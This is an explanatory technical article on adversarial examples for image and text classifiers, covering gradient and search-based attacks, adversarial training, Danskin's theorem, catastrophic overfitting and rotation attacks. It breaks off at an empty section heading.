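# Searching for adversarial examples without gradients, and training models on what the search finds

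## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong although the right answer has not changed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) gave an early report of the effect in image classifiers. A change that people hardly notice could make a network mislabel a picture, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The researchers found the change by maximising the network's prediction error. Most attacks on image models still work roughly this way, using derivatives to decide how to change each pixel. Other attacks try out candidate changes or exploit the model's structure instead, so they can work on models and inputs for which derivatives are missing or misleading. Developers use both kinds of attack to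 test models and for adversarial training, in which a model learns to answer correctly on adversarial examples made for it.

The limits on the attacker carry much of the definition. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square and fool any classifier, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out. Researchers therefore fix an allowed set first: all the altered versions of an input $x$ that the attacker may use. For images the usual choice is the L-infinity ball, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

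$$S(x)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } i\}$$

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon$ is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each may take up to 17 values within the ball. Even with this small $\varepsilon$, the ball can hold up to $17^{3072}$ images, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

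Other tasks need different sets. For text, the set might contain every sentence that permitted synonym swaps can produce. For malware, the altered program must still do its damage, but any amount of the file can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that distance-based sets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

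### Loss, margin and robust accuracy

A classifier computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities and predicts the most probable class. Whether the prediction is correct is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so attacks use a smoother quantity instead. One is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows as $p_y$ falls. Another is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the correct class, "cat", scores 5.0 and the runner-up, "dog", scores 3.5, the margin is 1.5. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero.

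Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model stays right under every change in the allowed set. No attack measures this directly. Suppose a model classifies 94 of 100 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 19 of them. Anyone can confirm those 19 failures by running the model on the altered images. For the other 75, the attack has shown only that the candidates it examined did not work. A better attack might break 30 more, so 75% is an upper bound on robust accuracy and may be far above the true value. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced the measured robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, from 75% to below 10% by changing the attack.

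Published evaluations often overstate robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on more than 50 published classifiers. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial safeguard, which is to modify the defence so that it certainly has adversarial examples and then rerun the same attack. If the attack misses those examples, its failure on the original defence is little evidence that the original is robust. Lower bounds on robust accuracy have to come from verifiers rather than attacks. Verifiers are programs that try to prove that an allowed set contains no adversarial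 example.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; here the attacker climbs the loss.) One step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_{x^t}L$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. Only the signs of the entries matter, because the ball limits each pixel separately and the attacker gains nothing by changing the less sensitive pixels by less. The projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ moves the result to the nearest point of the allowed set, which for this ball means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. The attack usually begins at a random point of the set.

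An image of two pixels is enough to see it work. Let $x=(0.50,\,0.20)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, with $\varepsilon=0.10$ and $\alpha=0.06$, and let a toy model with two classes have the margin $4x_1-6x_2$. For two classes the cross-entropy loss equals $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. Starting from the image itself:

- The margin is 0.80 and the loss 0.37. The derivative of the loss is −1.24 for the first pixel and +1.86 for the second, so the signs are −1 and +1.
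- The first step leads to (0.44, 0.26). Both values lie within their ranges, 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.10 to 0.30, so the projection changes nothing. The margin has fallen to 0.20 and the loss has risen to 0.60.
- The second step leads to (0.38, 0.32), which is outside on both counts. Clipping gives (0.40, 0.30), where the margin is −0.20. The model now gets the image wrong.

Because this toy model is linear, the signs of the gradient never change, and a single step of 0.10 would have reached the same corner. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this one-step version, called the fast gradient method, along with an early form of adversarial training. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the attack takes many small steps. Each step requires one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take roughly as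 much computation as three forward passes.

### Training on the results

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the worst allowed version $x'$ of each training input, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the average loss on those versions low. Training alternates between the two. In the inner loop, an attack raises the loss on each image in a small batch while the weights stay fixed; Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for CIFAR-10. In the outer loop, an ordinary training update lowers the loss on the altered images, which stay fixed. The attack then starts over on the next batch, using the updated weights.

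The weights influence which $x'$ is worst, and the update ignores that influence. Danskin's theorem allows this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the true inner maximum is the right gradient for the outer problem. Neural networks satisfy the conditions only loosely, since they have kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. How good the approximation has to be is a separate question. In practice, the adversarial loss went down steadily during training.

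The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Accuracy under attack and on unaltered images have both since improved. The most robust model at 8/255 listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images, where it is still almost six points behind the best ordinary classifier. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes adversarial training as still the leading defence.

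### Why PGD became the standard, and where it fails

A gradient attack climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and stops, even if other peaks are much higher. To compare the peaks, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The peaks they reached lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers, although one would expect a deep network to have many peaks of very different heights. If the peaks are all about equally high, it hardly matters which one an attack reaches. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, so training against PGD would protect against all such attacks.

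The experiment was a good reason to adopt PGD for images, but as the researchers acknowledged, restarting a gradient method finds only the maxima of the loss that gradients lead to, so higher, isolated maxima could exist. Stronger gradient attacks were also possible. Across 43 models, Croce and Hein found a mean robust accuracy of 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD setting with the cross-entropy loss. Automatic step sizes and a different loss lowered the mean to 48.53%.

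Some models have no gradient that an attack can follow. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its output stays constant under small changes and jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. Networks that store their numbers at low precision have a milder form of this problem because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains.

Discrete inputs cause a different difficulty, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and every permitted change is large. Even if the model is smooth, an attacker can't move a word part of the way towards its synonym. The same problem arises in images when the attacker may repaint a few pixels in any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the change in margin that the gradient predicts for repainting one pixel with the actual change. The correlation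 between them was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and it was negative on two others that had been trained against a gradient attack of this type.

Some loss surfaces have peaks of different heights. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a recent defence whose loss surface is so spiky that plain gradient steps are unlikely to make progress. Much of the spikiness came from random processing of the input, but after the evaluators switched the randomness off, the surface still had a substantial local maximum where gradient steps could get stuck.

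That defence is also a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack although adversarial examples still exist. The scale of the scores alone can cause it. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it moves $p_y$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this problem. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

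In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced gradient masking in defences to three causes: operations without a usable derivative, randomness at the time of use, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, seven depended on one of these. They broke six completely and one partially by repairing the gradients, for instance by replacing the problem operation with a smooth function in the backward pass. Masking therefore doesn't always require a search attack, but repairing gradients takes insight into the particular defence. A gradient-free attack can reveal masking without that insight, which is why evaluations such as *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) run one as a check.

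### What the attacker can see

The choice of attack also depends on access. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients and run PGD, or use methods that work through the network's structure piece by piece. The attacker can also use any attack that needs less access.

An attacker who sees only the model's output scores can't run a backward pass, but can still check whether a change to the input lowers the margin. The attacker can try random changes and keep those that lower it, or can estimate the slope. To estimate it, Uesato and colleagues randomly nudge every pixel up or down, run the model on the resulting image and on one with the opposite changes, and average the differences over many such pairs. Both approaches need many queries, which are runs of the model on candidate inputs.

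An attacker who sees only the model's final answer can't tell whether a change has brought the image closer to being misclassified. A change that cuts the margin from 1.5 to 0.2, for example, leaves the label the same. Methods that depend on gradients or scores therefore don't work, as *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those after which the answer is still wrong. The final changes were about as small as those of good gradient attacks, but the attack needed many more queries.

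An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute model and run a gradient attack on it. The resulting examples often fool the target model too. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats these transfer attacks as a separate scenario. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports substitutes trained with 800 label queries to digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the transferred examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

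Limited access is a fact of life for outsiders. People who test or train their own model have the weights, and Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume an attacker who has them too. For such people the reason to search is that gradients fail on the model or the allowed set at hand. The main families of search attack differ in what they range over and in what the attacker must have:

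| Search family | What it searches over | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration and random sampling | A short list, or a random sample, of allowed changes, such as small rotations of an image | Final answers; scores help to pick the worst case |
| Random and evolutionary search | Which pixels to change, and to what values | Output scores |
| Boundary walk | Misclassified inputs ever closer to the original | Final answers and one misclassified input to start from |
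| Branch and bound | Regions of the allowed set, split by which units of the network are active | Weights |
| Exact attacks on tree ensembles | Combinations of leaves that a single input can reach | The trees' thresholds and leaf values |
| Tree search (Monte Carlo tree search, A*) | Sequences of edits | Usually output scores |
| Word-substitution search | Which words to replace, and with which permitted substitutes | Usually output scores |
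| Search over files and records | Edits that keep a program working or a record valid | Scores or final answers, and the rules of the domain |
| Learned attackers | The weights of a second model that produces the inputs or moves | Results of many attempts against the target |

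## What adversarial training needs from a search method

All of these families can supply examples for adversarial training. PGD uses the input gradient only to find $x'$. The weight update that follows needs only the gradient with respect to the weights, which the program can compute at any $x'$, however the attacker found it.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured how much each of the two gradients matters. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against a single-step attack. The derivative of the network's units jumps from 0 to 1, and they substituted a smoother one in selected backward passes. Using the smoother derivative only in the attack raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 33.0% to 34.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by half a point. Using it only in the weight update raised accuracy under PGD to 35.8%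 and accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 points. Training with a search attack does not use the input gradient but still uses the weight gradient, which made more difference here.

### Danskin's theorem

For one training example, write the worst loss as a function of the weights:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)$$

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives the slope of $\varphi$ under these conditions:

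- The allowed set $S(x)$ is compact. For numerical inputs this means closed and bounded, as the L-infinity ball is. Every finite set is compact too.
- The loss is continuous in $x'$.
- The loss is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $x'$, and this gradient varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $x'$.

The slope of $\varphi$ in a direction $h$ is then

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{x'\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x',y)$$

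where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every $x'$ that attains the highest loss. If there is only one such $x'$, the gradient of $\varphi$ is simply the weight gradient of the loss at that input.

None of the conditions involves a derivative with respect to $x'$. Continuity in $x'$ is automatic on a finite set, so a list of sentences reachable by word swaps qualifies. The theorem is also easy to understand for a finite set when one candidate has a strictly higher loss than the rest. That candidate still has the highest loss after a small enough change in the weights, so $\varphi$ equals its loss near $\theta$ and has the same gradient there. For networks that aren't differentiable everywhere, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem, which still requires at least one exact maximiser.

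Suppose a film review is positive and the permitted swaps allow three wordings of it, A, B and C. A small classifier turns each wording into two numbers, multiplies them by the weights $\theta=(1.0,\,0.6)$ and adds the results to get the margin. The loss is again $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, and each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weights.

| Wording | Its two numbers | Margin | Loss | Loss after an update on C | Loss after an update on B |
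|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 0.184 | 0.176 | 0.181 |
| B | (2, −1) | 1.4 | 0.220 | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.503 | 0.635 |

Three forward passes are enough to find that C has the highest loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is (0.45, −0.90), so the update moves the weights to (0.955, 0.690), and the worst loss falls from 0.598 to 0.503. B's loss rises a little, but this doesn't affect the worst loss as long as B's loss stays below C's.

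### When several changes are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers $\varphi$ if the gradient isn't zero. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ were smooth, the opposite step would then lower it, but $\varphi$ can have a kink where two candidates tie, and there it can rise in both directions.

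Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, refuted the corollary with a counterexample. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, presents the counterexample with one weight $\theta$, one change $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the loss $\theta\delta$. The worst loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ maximises the loss. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent decreases $\theta$. But the worst loss is already at its minimum, so any step raises it.

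The same thing can happen when the model can still improve. With weights (1, 1), wordings B and C both have a loss of 0.313. An update on B raises C's loss to 0.343, and changing the step size doesn't help, because any step in that direction reduces C's margin. Averaging the two gradients gives a step that lowers both losses to 0.310.

Latorre and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction. It collects several adversarial examples for each input and computes their weight gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$. It then looks for the shortest weighted average of them:

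$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha_m\ge 0,\ \sum\alpha_m=1}\Big\|\sum_m\alpha_m g_m\Big\|^2$$

If the shortest average isn't zero, a small step against it lowers the loss on all $M$ examples.

It is less clear whether ties do much harm in practice. Like Mądry and colleagues, Cevher finds that attacks from different starting points end far apart with similar losses, so near-ties are common in training. On CIFAR-10, the new method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training when the networks had smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common layer type that rescales activations). On networks with the usual units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, which Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain. So the flaw in the theory is not yet a strong practical reason to abandon training on one example at a time.

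### What a weak search does

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search misses the exact maximum. The last column of the table shows what can happen when the search tries only A and B. The search returns B and understates the worst loss as 0.220 instead of 0.598. The update reduces B's loss to 0.202, so the training log shows an improvement, but the true worst loss rises to 0.635. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* has a one-dimensional example in which a suboptimal $x'$ gives a zero gradient, so training can't proceed.

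Mądry and colleagues partly justify training with inexact attacks. A local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller set around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that set, and training still makes progress on the examples the attack finds. But this argument supports robustness only to changes the attack can find. Any protection against other changes has to come from generalisation.

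A search can also maximise the wrong quantity. In an example with three classes, the correct class scores 1 for both of two candidates. The first candidate gives the other classes 0.9 each, so the model is still right, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.03. The second gives them 1.1 and −5, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.75. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first candidate, which does not fool the model. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) therefore criticise using one objective for both the attacker and the model update in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In their method, the attacker tries each wrong class in turn and maximises its score minus the correct class's score, while the update still minimises cross-entropy. Cevher's training curves for this method show no robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robust accuracy that often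 occurs late in adversarial training.

Gowal and colleagues had less success with a simpler attacker that also maximised the score difference. Under a 40-step attack, the resulting network was more accurate than one trained with cross-entropy throughout (54.7% versus 53.9%). Under a stronger set of attacks it was less accurate (48.8% versus 50.8%), and they attributed its larger drop to gradient masking. A search attack needs no smooth objective, so it can look for misclassification directly, but these results are a reason to check the trained model with a different attack.

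### The collapse of single-step training

The best-documented case of a model learning to resist its training attack without becoming robust involves the fast gradient method. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the method's examples and measured 95.1% accuracy on images from the same attack, higher than the 90.3% on unaltered images. Accuracy under PGD was 0.0%. The fast gradient method moved each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ or not at all, and the network had overfitted to this narrow set of changes.

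Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that small details of the attack decide whether this happens. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
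| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The 16/255 step fails because it pushes the pixels to the edge of the ball again, whatever the starting point. The researchers called the sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting and concluded that training examples need to span the whole allowed set but that the attack needn't be strong. An exact verifier confirmed that the robustness of successful runs was real on small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, proving 96.8% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.1$ after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, though, seven-step PGD was still more than four points better, so a stronger attack did help. Gowal and colleagues report that using fewer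 than seven steps often leads to gradient masking unless one takes special care, while using more than their usual ten brought no significant improvement.

Later papers explain how the collapse happens. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes it as the model learning to mask its gradients, so that a single step no longer points towards an adversarial example. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that the collapse isn't limited to the fast gradient method by producing it with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the model's decision changes. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial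 Training* (2026) compares the attack's pattern to a backdoor trigger, a planted signal that a model has learned to react to.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to track the collapse. Between two of these snapshots, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back. A three-step attack also failed to detect the collapse, since accuracy under it rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

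To prevent collapse, Pan measures robustness with ten-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. A modified single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. The reset doesn't prevent collapse with the plain fast gradient method, because the running average drifts along with the weights.

Attacks that search by comparing scores can stall too. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied Danskin's Descent Direction to a film-review classifier. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words and observes how the output changes, rose from 17.8% to 56.5%. But the model had also become almost 100% confident in every answer, so its scores gave the search hardly any guidance. This overconfidence came from a step that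 rescales each weight gradient to unit length. Ordinary training with that step added reached 47.2% without any adversarial examples. Rescaling the model's scores before the attack removed most of the apparent gain.

### What the search costs

The number of model runs needed to find the examples is the number of runs per example, times the number of examples, times the number of epochs (passes through the training data). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Gowal and colleagues train for 200 epochs, so each run per example adds 10 million runs. The table measures compute in forward passes and counts a forward and backward pass together as three. Every row includes one weight update per image per epoch.

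| Attack used in training | Runs to find one example | Cost per image and epoch | Cost of the whole training | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 30 million | 1 |
| Worst of 10 random samples | 10 forward | 13 | 130 million | 4.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 forward and backward | 33 | 330 million | 11 |
| Search with 1,000 queries | 1,000 forward | 1,003 | 10 billion | 334 |

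Gowal and colleagues took about an hour and a half to train a standard network with ten-step PGD on 32 specialised processor cores. At the same speed per pass, training with a 1,000-query search would take nearly two days. This is an upper estimate, because the search can stop as soon as it succeeds on an image. It still uses all 1,000 queries on every image where it fails.

The number of epochs matters as much as the number of queries. Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD with only ten epochs of seven-step training by changing the learning-rate schedule and using half-precision arithmetic. If ten epochs were also enough with a 1,000-query search, training would take about 500 million forward passes, one and a half times the computation of ten-step PGD over 200 epochs.

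### Ways to spend less

Offline generation runs the attack once against a fixed model and adds the results to the training data. Raina and colleagues call this the simplest and most common form of adversarial training for text. With 1,000 queries per image, the attack takes 50 million forward passes. Training for 200 epochs on both the original and the altered images adds 60 million, so the total is a third of the compute for ten-step PGD. However, the examples are worst cases for the old weights, and the model may learn to answer them correctly while new adversarial examples appear. Online generation attacks the current weights at every training step, as the min-max objective requires, but it must run the search again each time. A compromise is to repeat the offline search every few epochs. Measurements of the difference between offline and online generation appear with the word-substitution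 attacks.

Storing past attacks can also reduce the number of queries. Trying twenty stored changes on an input takes twenty queries, and the full search runs only if none of them works. Even a starting point taken from different images can help. When Wong and colleagues began each single-step attack from the change left over from the previous batch, accuracy under PGD was 42.37% instead of zero. "Free" adversarial training reduces computation further by using one backward pass for both the attack and the weight update, repeating each batch several times. In discussing this method, *SORA* (2026) points to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on many inputs.

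Keeping a store of old attacks may also stop the model from forgetting how to resist them. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, proves that alternating between the best attack on the current model and the best model for that attack may never converge, even for a linear classifier. Training on old attacks alongside new ones is a natural response, but their proof doesn't show that it works.

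The attacker can also try fewer candidates. In the table, ten random samples take less than half the compute of ten PGD steps. For small families of changes, such as rotations, the worst of the ten samples can be a useful training example.

A learned attacker spreads the computation needed for search across inputs. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) trains a second network that takes an image and produces a distribution of changes to it. Running this network generates new attacks without a fresh search. The standard form of Danskin's theorem doesn't cover this method, because the set of possible distributions may not be compact, so the researchers had to add assumptions to recover the theorem's result. Later work with language models trains the attacker on the outcomes of its own attempts.

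## Small sets of changes: grids and random samples

Turning a photograph slightly and shifting it by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value, often by far more than 8/255. Yet three numbers describe the whole change: an angle and two distances. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attacker who may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. The pixel at position $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

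$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

Most pixels land between pixel positions in the new image, so the program interpolates. It also fills the empty corners with black. People still recognise the object.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the angle and the shifts:

- **Gradient attack.** The interpolation is differentiable, so the program can compute how the loss changes with each of the three numbers. The attack starts from a random setting and takes 200 gradient steps, each 1% of the permitted range.
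- **Grid search.** The attack tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, 775 settings in all.
- **Worst of 10.** The attack tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

| Accuracy of ordinarily trained models | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
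| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient attack did badly. On photographs, its 200 steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random rotation and shift, which reduced it to 60.9% on CIFAR-10 and 63.4% on ImageNet. Lost image content does not explain the grid's success. When the researchers added a black border so that nothing could leave the frame, the grid search still lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.6%.

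### Why gradients fail and counting works

To see what had gone wrong, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the sideways shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them low, so a gradient attack easily got stuck on a low one. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. An ImageNet model may get an image wrong at one angle, right at a slightly larger one and wrong again further on. In the pixel attacks of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, the peaks were all about equally high. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that the peaks are a worse obstacle when there are so few dimensions, presumably because an attack stuck on a low peak has few directions in which to leave it.

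The chance that random sampling finds an error depends on the fraction of settings that fool the model, not on the shape of the surface. If a fifth of all settings fool the model on some image, ten samples include at least one of them with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If only one setting in a hundred does, the probability falls to 10%. Most images in the experiment had only a small number of fooling settings, but for a significant fraction of images, 20% or more of the grid fooled the model. This is why ten samples work so well, and why the grid finds many errors that they miss.

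Searching the whole grid is feasible only because there are just three parameters. With five values for each, three parameters give 125 combinations and ten give almost 10 million. Trying every combination is infeasible for the thousands of pixel values in an image.

The grid still leaves gaps of 2 degrees between neighbouring angles. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tried a grid of 7,500 settings on some of their models and found only slightly lower accuracy than with 775. Ruling out errors between grid points requires a limit on how fast the loss can change. If the loss can rise by at most 0.1 per degree, the loss at an untested angle can exceed the highest tested loss by at most 0.1, since every angle is within one degree of a tested one. *Towards Verifying the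 Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) builds on this idea with a method that repeatedly divides the space of transformations and can give lower and upper bounds on the worst loss whenever it stops. It took seconds for an ImageNet photograph and a standard network. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, computed bounds on the pixel values that rotation, scaling, shearing and translation can produce, and settled up to 32% more test cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier verifiers.

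The problem persists in newer models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models, which take both images and text, handle basic geometric transformations of photographs well but do much worse with sketches and unfamiliar scripts.

### Training on the worst of ten

Running the full grid at every training step would multiply the cost by hundreds, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten. For each image they drew ten random settings, ran the model on all ten versions and updated the weights on the one with the highest loss. They put the cost at about six times that of ordinary training. (The cost table in the previous section has 4.3, because it counts a backward pass as two forward passes and they count it as one.)

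| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| One random setting per image | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| PGD on pixels | 80.2% | 6.0% | not tested | not tested |

On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and barely improved robustness, while training on the worst of ten raised accuracy under the grid by 21 points without reducing ordinary accuracy. The researchers improved robustness further by also having the model classify several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each input and taking the most common answer. The best combinations of training and voting reached 81.5% accuracy under the grid on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet.

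Training against pixel attacks hardly helped on CIFAR-10 and hurt on MNIST, where accuracy under the grid attack fell from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training protects against the changes it includes, and even a seemingly minor detail, such as how the corners of a rotated image are filled, can affect that protection. A CIFAR-10 model trained on random rotations with black corners kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack that also used black corners, but only 40.6% when the attack filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture.

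Yang and colleagues offer a reason why robustness to rotation needn't reduce accuracy. They assume that every image belongs to exactly one family of rotated and shifted versions, and that the right answer is the same throughout the family. They prove that, with unlimited data, the most robust classifier is then also the most accurate on unaltered images. The proof does not apply to pixel changes, because the same image can lie in the L-infinity balls of many others. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training on the worst of ten raised accuracy on unaltered images from 95.5% to 96.0%.

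Their experiments also suggest that accuracy depended on more than the search. Under the 775-point grid, their CIFAR-10 model reached 58.3% when trained with random augmentation and 71.2% when trained on the worst of ten random settings per image. Adding a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the original and the altered image raised the second figure to 77.5%. With the penalty and just one random setting per image, accuracy was 73.2%, so improving the training objective helped more than improving the search and took much less computation. Going from ten samples to twenty improved accuracy only slightly and took about three times as long to train.

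The gradient attack is too weak to test a model, but it evidently supplies good training examples. With one version of the penalty, training with five gradient steps gave 77.8%, and training with the worst of ten gave 75.9%. This fits the earlier point that the inner maximisation need not be exact.

### Evolution strategies for cameras and lights

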